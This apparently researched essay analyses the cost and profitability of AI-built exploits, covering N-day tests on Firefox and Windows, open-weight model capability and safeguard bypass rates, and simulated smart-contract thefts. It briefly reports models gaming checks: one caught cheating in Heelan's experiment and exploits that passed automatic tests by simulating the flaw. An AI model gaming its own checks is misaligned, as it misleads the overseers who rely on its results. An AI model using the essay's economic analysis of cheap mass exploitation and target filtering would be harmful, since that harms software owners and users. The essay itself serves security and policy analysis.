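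Heelan gave each model ten runs, and a run that used its full allowance cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and about $50, but he was running four agents at once, so he estimates the true cost was closer to $150.

Heelan concludes that "token throughput over time", meaning how much model output an attacker can pay for, will soon limit the attacker's capacity, rather than the number of hackers employed. As the challenges got harder, he could still find solutions by spending more, until his budget ran out. He thinks this will hold for any task where an agent can search for a solution without human help and check it quickly and accurately. He is also "almost certain", though he did not test it, that agents could produce working exploits in less than a week for a huge number of routers and internet cameras, which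 belong to the long tail.

heise's *AI and Security*, a commentary from the German technology publisher, took the result seriously because Heelan had published his prompts and tools and checked the exploits rigorously, catching one of the models trying to cheat. It notes that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford a thousand times the $50. Heelan himself is more careful about what the experiment covers. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, or less, and is at least ten times simpler. The models also used known gaps in the protections and did not discover general ways to defeat them, although he adds that human exploit writers usually do the same.

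Others questioned whether experts were no longer needed. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter argued that Heelan had used his own expertise to design the experiment, and simonw expected that any organisation trying this would need specialists to set up and run the agents. Another replied that preparing a task once is different from supervising every attempt, because the same set-up can serve many runs. If that is right, expertise becomes a fixed cost that an attacker can spread over many exploits, and Heelan's conclusion should be qualified rather than abandoned.

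Another objection was that automatic checks work for flaws like the one in QuickJS but not for mistakes in a program's logic, which cause no crash and cross no obvious boundary. CVE-GENIE weakens this objection a little. For one flaw that let strangers delete other people's data, it wrote a check that created a record, ran the exploit and tested whether the record was gone. It could write this check because the CVE entry explained what the flaw allowed, as entries for N-days usually do.

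Several commenters expected defenders to benefit equally, since they can run the same agents before releasing software, but that advantage is small for N-days.

### Three prices for one exploit

These experiments do not all report the same kind of price. Researchers can divide their spending by the number of runs, which gives a price per attempt, or by the number of successes, which gives a price per success. The price per success is higher because it includes the failures. On average,

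price per success = price per attempt ÷ success rate

The cost of a successful run is easily confused with the cost per success, which also counts failed runs. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports that its system, *VulnSage*, spent an average of $0.53 on successful runs against JavaScript software, $0.93 on failed runs, and $0.64 across all runs. Those averages imply that about 72% of runs succeeded, so the cost per success was about $0.89, and the cost of a successful run understates it by 40%. Failed runs cost more because an agent stops when it succeeds and otherwise keeps going until it gives up or runs out of money. In CVE-GENIE, too, a success typically cost about $2 and a failure up to $4.

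Fang's $8.80 is a price per successful run, so it counts repeated successes on an easy vulnerability several times. An attacker needs only one. Dividing total spending by the number of different vulnerabilities exploited gives a fairer comparison:

| Experiment | Price per attempt | Vulnerabilities exploited | Spending per vulnerability exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | $3.52 | 13 of 15 | $20 |
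| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o, costliest agent | $1.70 | 5 of 40 | $68 |
| Ullah and colleagues, o3 and o4-mini | $2.77 | 428 of 841 | $5 to $16 |
| Heelan, GPT-5.2, hardest scenario | $50 | 1 of 1 | $150 |

The first two rows assume five runs on every vulnerability, so an attacker who stopped at the first success would pay less. The figure for CVE-GENIE is a range because the system made up to three passes over the CVEs it had not yet reproduced, and the paper leaves unclear whether $2.77 covers all the passes for a CVE or only one. Each success cost about $5 in the first case and at most about $16 in the second. The vulnerabilities differ too much in difficulty for the rows to show a trend. The cost of exploiting simple flaws has kept falling, however. In *PoCEvolve* (2026), a system that writes exploits from patches averaged $0.09 to $0.25 per vulnerability.

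The price per usable attack is higher still, because some exploits that a system counts as successes do not work. *AnyPoC* (2026) found by manual checking that about half of the proofs of concept from ordinary coding agents were invalid or did nothing. *PoC-Gym* (2026) found exploits that had passed an automatic test without ever reaching the vulnerable code, in some cases because the model had simulated the flaw. If half of all counted successes are false, the real price per success doubles, and the time spent checking them adds to it. This weakens the earlier argument that an exploit checks itself by either working or failing. The argument holds when the attacker tries the exploit on a real target, but a check written by the model can be wrong in the same way as the exploit.

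### From a test copy to a real system

A genuine exploit in a laboratory is only part of an attack. CVE-GENIE counted a vulnerability as reproduced once an exploit visibly triggered it, and for some flaws that meant only crashing a program. A crash can be used for vandalism or extortion, but it does not let an attacker read data. CVE-GENIE also installed the vulnerable version itself and adjusted the set-up until the flaw was reachable. Real owners may have switched off the affected feature or put the program behind a firewall, and an attacker has to find the owners who haven't. CVE-Bench gave its agents the target's address and the details they needed to interact with it.

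No one defended the test systems either. Heelan thinks this matters most for the later stages of an intrusion, such as moving through a network and taking data without being noticed. An agent can fail a thousand times on its own copy of a program, and the attacker pays only for the computing. On a live network, one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the attack, so the attacker cannot simply buy more attempts. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that run production systems unaided, since those agents would face a similar problem. Anthropic, which later tested newer models on patched flaws, also lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate costs, but regards exploit development as the step that a shortage of expertise had limited most.

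Of the terms in the value formula, these experiments measured only the cost of developing the exploit, and for simple flaws in open-source software that cost was close to zero by late 2025. At the $30 profit per victim in the earlier invented example, three victims would cover even the $68 cost in CVE-Bench. Whether such an attack is profitable depends almost entirely on how many unpatched systems the attacker can reach and what each victim is worth after expenses.

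The experiments also left out a large part of what organisations need to patch. All four used open-source software, which researchers can install and study freely. Fang's and Zhu's teams also dropped any vulnerability they could not reproduce, so their success rates cover only flaws already shown to be exploitable. Attacking closed-source commercial products means working from the finished program, and none of the experiments measured what that costs.

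## Anthropic's June 2026 test on patched vulnerabilities

On 8 June 2026, Anthropic published a price for exploiting closed-source software. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested the company's models on 18 patched vulnerabilities, or N-days, in the Firefox browser and 21 in Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. Turning a patch into an exploit used to be slow work for specialists, which gave defenders time to install the patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

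Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, triggered 13 of those 14. Whether this makes Microsoft's ratings wrong depends on what the model achieved and what the ratings were meant to predict.

### The vulnerabilities and the tests of success

Xiao and colleagues ran six models on the Firefox flaws, including Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 (which Heelan had used in January), and later models up to Opus 4.8. Anthropic sold all of them except Mythos Preview to the public, but for this test it switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests.

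All 18 Firefox flaws were in the component that runs JavaScript, the most common way into a browser in real attacks. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone could read the fixes a median of 19 days before users received them. The models received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the program with and without the fix. They did not get the original bug report or internet access. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads its own updates and the user only has to restart it.

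The 21 Windows flaws were in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft had disclosed them in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised a published exploit. The models worked from the program before and after the change and Microsoft's short public description, which is what an attacker would have on the day of the patch. All 21 let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The researchers picked this type because a program can easily check whether an attack has worked. An attacker on the internet would first need another way into the machine, so an exploit for one of these flaws is worth less alone than one that also gets the attacker in.

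The test had two levels of success, a crash and a working exploit. A crash proved that the model had located the flaw and could trigger it on demand. For Firefox, it counted only if the same input left the patched version running. A working exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach in Firefox, or give the ordinary account full control in Windows. For Windows, the graders ran each submission again on a fresh machine, and a language model checked for cheating. This standard was stricter than CVE-GENIE's, which for some flaws accepted a crash as a complete reproduction.

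### Eighteen crashes and eight exploits

Mythos Preview had three tries at each vulnerability, with these results:

| Outcome | Successes | First success | Last success | Cost of model use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox crash | 14 of 18 | 12 minutes | about 3 hours | not given |
| Firefox exploit | 8 of 18 | just under 1 hour | about 12 hours | not given |
| Windows crash | 18 of 21 | 31 minutes | within 6 hours | $2,200 |
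| Windows exploit | 8 of 21 | not given | 18 hours | $15,700 |

The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek, and the other figures come from the study. Each time given is for the fastest of the three tries, measured from the start of that try, so an attacker would have to run all three at once to finish this quickly.

Some press reports confused crashes with full exploits. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* says the model produced exploits for 18 of the Windows flaws, the first in 31 minutes, at less than $2,000 each. Mythos Preview actually produced crashes for 18 of the flaws (86%), the first in 31 minutes, at about $120 each. It built full exploits for only eight (38%), at an average of about $2,000 each. A crash lets someone who already has an account stop the machine from working, but not take control of it.

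The $2,000 per success includes the cost of failed tries. If it doesn't include the $2,200 for the crashes, the figure would be about $2,240. Either way, it is far above the $5 to $150 that researchers had spent per exploited vulnerability in open-source software, but a criminal could recover it from a modest number of victims. At the $30 profit per victim in the earlier invented example, 67 victims would cover the $2,000.

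Anthropic had already published costs for Linux exploits when it announced Mythos Preview in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and another that cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. These are weaker evidence than the Windows figure, because the team selected them as the best demonstrations. The team had started with 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. Both published exploits also need a permission that most hardened machines withhold. In a few other Linux cases, the model referred to exploits that people had already published. The later test avoided this problem for Windows by using recent flaws.

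The April figures for finding new flaws show how much an attacker saves by starting from a known one. In the OpenBSD search that Vauda cites, the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs it would be, so finding the flaw meant paying for the whole search. An attacker exploiting an N-day avoids that cost because the software's maker has already paid for the search.

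Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon". Their Windows test fell short of this, producing eight exploits in 18 hours and none for 13 other flaws. They also compare their results with WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread across the world in 2017, 59 days after the patch, but the attackers may have spent some of those days on other things. Even so, 18 hours is short compared with the time defenders take to install patches. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. For Firefox, the model produced its first exploit within an hour of seeing a fix that was still 18 days from release.

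### What Microsoft's labels forecast

Microsoft began rating exploitability because customers wanted help deciding which updates to install first. Microsoft (2008) announced an index that would predict whether anyone would release working exploit code for a vulnerability and identify cases where this would probably never happen. An early Microsoft guide limited the forecast to the 30 days after a security bulletin. Today's labels instead forecast whether attackers will exploit the vulnerability. The two forecasts can differ because someone can publish an exploit that no criminal ever uses.

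Microsoft labels a vulnerability "less likely" when an attacker would probably have difficulty exploiting it, because the exploit code may need expertise or precise timing, or give inconsistent results. It uses "unlikely" when working exploit code will probably not be used in real attacks. Someone might still trigger such a vulnerability and cause abnormal behaviour, but Microsoft expects the full impact of exploitation to be more limited.

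By these definitions, most of Anthropic's result is consistent with Microsoft's labels. Microsoft distinguishes between triggering a vulnerability and exploiting it, and the 13 crashes count only as triggering. The clearest conflict is one flaw labeled "unlikely", for which Mythos Preview built an exploit that gave full control of the machine. Microsoft appears to have been wrong that this flaw's impact would be limited.

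The crashes suggest that the labels didn't predict which flaws a model could trigger. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of the 14 low-rated flaws (93%) and five of the other seven (71%). The difference may be due to chance because there were so few cases.

The evidence on full exploits is thinner, because Xiao and colleagues do not say how many of the eight were for low-rated flaws, apart from the one rated "unlikely". The model triggered only five of the seven higher-rated flaws, so presumably at least three of the eight exploits were for low-rated ones. If it was exactly three, the model exploited five of the seven higher-rated flaws and three of the 14 others, and Microsoft's ratings would still have been a useful guide to what a model could exploit. If the exploits were spread evenly, about five would have been for low-rated flaws, and the ratings would have been no guide at all.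 A breakdown of the exploits by rating would settle this, and would be better evidence about the ratings than the 13 crashes are.

Even if Anthropic's model had exploited all eight low-rated flaws, that would not refute a forecast about what attackers will do. Suppose attackers exploit 2% of vulnerabilities labelled "less likely" and 20% of those labelled "more likely". The labels would be useful even if a laboratory showed that it could exploit every one of those vulnerabilities. They would fail if the 2% rose towards the 20%. Testing for that means following labelled vulnerabilities over time and counting attacks, which Anthropic's experiment was not designed to do. The flaws also date from January and February, so Microsoft rated them before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model it tested, in April.

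The experiment does challenge the cost estimate behind the forecast. Xiao and colleagues write that the rating system is "calibrated to human researchers". Microsoft's own account supports this, since its analysts judge how likely exploit code is by a method like the one outside researchers use to write it. If a model can do the same work for $2,000, a rating based on scarce expertise is out of date. Microsoft could presumably run a strong model on each patch before release and factor in the result. The rating's other input, the record of recent attacks, would still lag, because it can show a change in attackers' behaviour only after the change has begun.

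The labels also affect how long flaws stay open. Microsoft recommends installing every update, but tells customers who need to choose that they can install the updates for low-rated flaws later. Those flaws then remain on more systems for longer, which raises the number of victims in the value formula. This did little harm while the flaws were also expensive to exploit. An attacker who can build exploits cheaply might do best with the flaws that Microsoft has rated low.

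Most vulnerabilities fall into that group. In one sample of 195, Microsoft rated 163 "less likely" to be exploited and three "unlikely", against 24 "more likely" and five already exploited. If cheaper exploits made the two low ratings uninformative, a defender who had planned to patch 29 flaws quickly would have 166 more to consider.

### Defences that work by being tedious

The "less likely" label is based largely on the effort an attack would take, and many of the protections built into modern software work by increasing that effort. In their April post, Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that impose "hard barriers" from those that rely mainly on friction, which makes an attack slow and laborious but not impossible. They expect the second kind to weaken considerably, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly.

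Suppose a protection adds 40 hours of expert work to an exploit, at $100 an hour. It raises the attacker's cost by $4,000, so an attack that would otherwise have earned $3,000 no longer pays. If a model can do the same work for $40, the attack still earns $2,960. The protection itself hasn't changed, but it deterred the attacker only because the work was expensive. A hard barrier doesn't weaken in this way, because the program's design makes the action impossible however many times the attacker tries.

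In practice the two kinds of barrier overlap. The post's examples of hard barriers include the random placement of the kernel's code in memory, which hides its location from attackers. Mythos Preview got past this in several exploits by combining the original flaw with another that revealed the location. This type of barrier means the attacker needs a second flaw, so its strength depends on how hard that flaw is to find. Finding one has become easier too, but unlike a tedious task, the search may fail however fast it is done, because the second flaw may not exist.

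The April post also reports a failure that fits the distinction. Mythos Preview found several Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of protection. It succeeded only with attacks that start from an account on the same machine.

More systematic evidence came in May from *ExploitBench*, a set of 41 patched flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Lee and Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it to measure how far towards a full exploit a model gets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the models compared could trigger the flaws. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get further, past V8's sandbox, a barrier around the memory that a web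 page's code uses. It got through the sandbox in more than half of the cases and took full control of the V8 program in 21 of the 41. No other model took full control with the same tools, though one did so twice with its developer's own tools.

The sandbox therefore stopped Opus 4.6, but the next generation got past it with great difficulty. Whether a defence is hard to beat or merely tedious seems to depend partly on the attacker's ability, and defenders can't be sure which kind they have until a stronger model tries. One of the exploits also worked almost every time, although the published exploits for the same flaw were unreliable. Inconsistent results are one of Microsoft's reasons for rating a flaw "less likely" to be exploited, so that reason may weaken as well.

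Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent whole classes of memory errors, and adding protections that rule out entire types of attack. Both would reduce the number of flaws that need patching, while faster patching only shortens how long attackers can use each one.

### Public models and the role of safeguards

The models that the public could buy in June could not do much of what Mythos Preview did. Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. On Windows, the public models did well at the preliminary step of causing a crash, with 13 crashes for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and 15 for Opus 4.8. None produced a full exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close several times.

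The gap was similar in *ExploitGym*, another benchmark from May, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions built from 898 patched flaws. With two hours per flaw and some common protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 with cases where the model got in through a different flaw, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Cheng and colleagues ran the Anthropic models themselves in both benchmarks, then sent their *ExploitBench* records to that benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

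Xiao and colleagues write that the limit on N-day attacks is now a few thousand dollars and access to a model through its developer's paid service. In June, lack of access stopped most criminals, rather than lack of money. The claim was too strong for Windows, since the only model that could carry out such attacks at that price was one that Anthropic did not sell to the public. The public models were also tested without the safeguards that customers face. Their results therefore show what someone could do after getting around those safeguards, or with permission to work without them, such as a security company in Anthropic's verification programme.

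That protection was temporary. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. The first became widely available in about three months. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Anyone who has the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, can run the model on their own computers. Among the models Z.ai compared on *ExploitBench*, GLM-5.3 came behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

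Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They judged it similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits. They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, and the test covered only simple techniques, so it doesn't show that Claude's safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the underlying exploit count as 50 successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview.

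The quality of a model's safeguards hardly matters once someone has downloaded the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce restrictions on weights that are on someone else's machine. It also covers a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received.

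### How far open-weight models trail

If safeguards only bind closed models, they delay attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber ability of closed models released about four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with Opus 4.6, released that February.

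The most recent estimate, published on 16 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber ability. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview implies a shorter lag, since the two models were released less than five months apart. The estimates may differ because the tests cover different skills. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and a model can be closer to the best models at building exploits than at cyber tasks overall.

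*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded in June that it no longer mattered much who had access to Mythos Preview. That may go too far, because a half-year head start is long enough to fix many flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access for this purpose, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a head start helps with N-days only if organisations use it to install patches, and attackers can use the resulting fixes to develop exploits.

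### Outside checks on the results

The security company Intel 471 described Anthropic's April data as a curated sample and noted that Anthropic had not published its rates of false positives or overall success. It also doubted that more exploit code would help attackers who need reliable exploits. The June study partly addresses these criticisms by reporting the number of flaws tried and the number of failures. It doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 21 Windows flaws, beyond giving their type and dates. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it had restricted Mythos Preview after judging the model dangerous, and a weak result would have made that decision look unnecessary.

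Independent tests support the general finding about the model. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks without human help. This is consistent with Heelan's view that the later stages of an intrusion are harder to automate. Neither of Anthropic's N-day tests included those stages.

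Other developers' models can now do similar work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 exploits that give an ordinary user full control. If all those exploits came from the reproduced flaws, the model exploited 55% of those flaws.

The closest thing to a repeat of the June study came in October, when Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. They used the whole browser, whereas Anthropic had used one component on its own. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without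 the visitor clicking anything. Each success took under 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. The researchers met no refusals from any company that supplied the model.

The $1,000 covers one more exploit after the preparation is complete. Ament and colleagues had already spent over $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment, or about $17,000 per version when split across the six versions. An attacker who kept exploiting new releases could spread that cost over more versions, and a less careful one might spend less. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

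The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does suggest that well-built barriers can still make exploitation expensive, even for an attacker who has the published fix. The team did not test open-weight models on closed-source software, so Anthropic's Windows prices and its comparison with Microsoft's labels still haven't been independently checked.

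## Smart contracts, where cost and return can both be counted

The experiments on published vulnerabilities measured what an exploit costs, but what an attacker would earn from it remained a guess, as it does for nearly all software except smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger such as Ethereum. People use these contracts to trade, lend and issue cryptocurrency, and no bank or clerk approves the transactions. If a flaw lets a stranger withdraw the funds, the flaw is worth roughly the amount they could take that day, which anyone can look up. In November 2025 an attacker used a flaw in Balancer, a trading application, to take more than $120 million from its users.

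Every computer on such a network runs the same transactions in the same order and gets the same result. Researchers can therefore copy the ledger from a given day, run an exploit on the copy and see from the final balance how much a thief would have gained, without touching real money.

### Past thefts, repeated in simulation

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The work was a joint project of Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. For each contract, an AI agent received the source code and balances and had an hour to find a flaw and write an exploit. An exploit counted as a success if it gained the agent at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Ten models each had eight tries at every contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 and took $550.1 million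 in simulated money.

Accounts of most of these thefts had been public for years, and the models might have remembered them, so the researchers looked separately at the 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 had more recent training data, which left 20 contracts to test it on. It exploited 13 of those, for $3.7 million. According to the researchers, models from a year earlier had exploited 2% of the recent contracts, for about $5,000.

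Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the money, and one supplied about $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million. GPT-5 exploited that same contract but got only $1.12 million, because it did not go on to drain the other places where the flaw applied, as Opus 4.5 did. In the value formula, this is a difference in the number of victims.

Xiao and her co-authors also checked whether harder exploits bring in more money. Among 48 contracts that attackers exploited in 2025, the size and complexity of the code had almost no correlation with the amount stolen. The amount depended instead on how much money the contract held at the time.

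They conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits on their own. This slightly overstates the result, because they had removed thefts that relied on deception or stolen keys and took the rest from a single public catalogue. The $550.1 million is also not profit, as they acknowledge. They already knew that every contract in the set had a flaw, while a real attacker would also have to pay to search contracts that have none.

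### The scan of 2,849 contracts

To include that cost, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaw. They started with the 9.4 million contracts put on Binance Smart Chain, a large blockchain, between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Herley's attackers struggled to tell from outside which victims were worth the trouble. Here, attackers could make most of that selection with four filters on public data, at almost no cost.

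Each model had one try at each contract. Both found the same number of previously unknown vulnerabilities, two, and their exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation. The researchers give full accounts only for GPT-5, which was cheaper to run:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Total cost of 2,849 runs | $3,476 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
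| Profit per exploit | $109 |

The value formula gives ($1,847 × 2) − $3,476 = $218, or about 6% of revenue. On average, a run cost $1.22 and brought in $1.30.

The profit came from only two finds, and the scan would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either one. The costs also include only the fees for using the model. At the $50 an hour that Fang's team assumed for an expert, the $218 profit would pay for a little over four hours of work, and building the agent surely took longer.

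Other people were searching for flaws too. Four days after the agents found one of the two, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer recovered the money at risk from the other flaw before the researchers had finished arranging a rescue. Only the first person to reach the money gets it, so if rivals had reached half of it first, the scan would have lost about $1,630.

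### When only the price of computing changes

Suppose the two finds and the revenue stay as they were, and only the price of running the model moves:

| Price of computing | Total cost | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% higher | $3,824 | −$130 | −4% |
| As in October 2025 | $3,476 | $218 | 6% |
| 22% lower | $2,711 | $983 | 27% |
| 50% lower | $1,738 | $1,956 | 53% |
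| 70% lower | $1,043 | $2,651 | 72% |
| 90% lower | $348 | $3,346 | 91% |

The margin was so thin that a 22% fall in the price of computing would more than quadruple the profit. Later falls would add less, because the profit could not exceed $3,694 even if computing were free.

The 22% is the average fall, from one generation of Claude models to the next, in the number of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) needed for a successful exploit. Over four generations, in just under six months, Xiao's team puts the total fall at 70.2% in one place and 65.8% in another. Either figure would make this kind of attack comfortably profitable, but the saving probably doesn't apply to a scan, because the researchers measured it on successful runs, and 2,847 of GPT-5's 2,849 runs found nothing. The cost of a scan depends mainly on how many tokens a model uses before it gives up on a sound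 contract.

Cheaper computing has a larger effect on which contracts are worth checking. At one find in about 1,425 runs, an exploit had to bring in $1,738 on average to pay for the search. If runs cost a tenth as much, it would need only $174, so an attacker could lower the $1,000 filter and search smaller contracts. This is the long-tail argument of 2025 with measured numbers, although the find rate might differ among smaller contracts.

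Still, the return can change more than the cost. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the researchers found it in October, but it would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract's tokens traded most heavily. At the June value, the scan would have made about $16,700 at the original computing price, far more than free computing could have added in October.

### What newer models took in 2026

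In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues updated SCONE-bench with 12 exploits from after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts for $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but the 12 contracts vary so much in size that this rate depends heavily on whether a model happens to solve one or two of the largest. They reported no costs for these runs and did not repeat the scan, so the only measured margin is still the one from October 2025.

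More recent costs come from *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), which gave agents 200 past thefts to reproduce. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at an average cost of $2.39 per case, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, took $44.7 million at $0.37. GPT-5.5 therefore took about $120,000 for every dollar spent, compared with $1.06 in GPT-5's scan. Better models explain little of the gap, because the CyberChainBench agents were told which contract and function contained the flaw, and every case was a theft that had already succeeded. Some cases date from as early as 2020, so the models' training data may also have included accounts of them.

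Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reported weaker results in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They tested five agents on 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, with up to six hours for each and no hints. None of the 110 attempts produced a profit, although the best agent detected the flaw in 65% of the cases graded. The agents mostly ran out of time reading code, gave up after failed transactions or did not understand the other contracts involved.

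Peng's team was responding to a benchmark with more optimistic results. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploit tasks, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. But the vulnerabilities tested came mainly from auditing competitions, and the agents attacked them on a blank test network without other people's contracts or balances. OpenAI warned that heavily used contracts undergo more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit.

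Peng's result of zero out of 110 is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where an older model exploited 13 of 20. The set-ups probably account for much of the difference. SCONE-bench agents had eight tries, a tool for finding the best way to exchange tokens, and a starting balance of a million units of simulated currency. Peng's agents had to assemble the tokens for an attack themselves. One of the team works at BlockSec, a blockchain security company that benefits if human auditors are still needed, but the result is still a useful warning that a model's success rate depends on the tools around it. An attacker would have to build or obtain those tools, and the $3,476 doesn't include that cost.

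Actual thefts loosely fit a pattern of cheaper attacks on smaller targets. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites the security company Immunefi, which counted 207 incidents in the first half of the year, the most in any six months, with losses of about $972 million. Losses from exploits of decentralised finance, the trading and lending services built on smart contracts, were 74% below their 2022 peak. Cheaper exploits might lead to more, smaller thefts, but so might lower cryptocurrency prices or better protection of the largest contracts.

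### What carries over to other software

Xiao and Killian's team describe their results as a lower bound on the economic impact of models' wider cyber abilities, since the same code-reading skills apply elsewhere. The skills probably carry over, but the profit may not, because several features of smart contracts make it unusually easy to earn money from exploiting them.

An attacker can test an exploit on an exact copy of the target, as the researchers did, until it works. The real attack is then nearly the same as the last test, so Heelan's concern that one wrong move on a live network may alert the defenders hardly applies. The code is also often public. Huang and colleagues found published source code for 79% of their 541 cases, and the scan included only contracts that had it. By contrast, Mythos Preview's exploits for Windows, which is closed-source, cost about $2,000 each even though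 the model knew where to look.

At the average price, GPT-5's runs on the two flawed contracts in the scan cost $2.44 together. The other $3,474 went on searching contracts where it found nothing, which an N-day attacker can skip.

Most smart contracts can't be patched. In 388 of Huang's 541 cases, the owners could not replace the code after putting it on the blockchain, so the evidence from contracts has little bearing on how quickly organisations should install updates. Where a fix was possible, models were poor at writing one. The best success rate was only about a quarter, because a patch had to stop the attack and still let ordinary transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also left ordinary use working. Agents scored much higher on ordinary software, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the tests of a good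 patch differ. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, and OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%.

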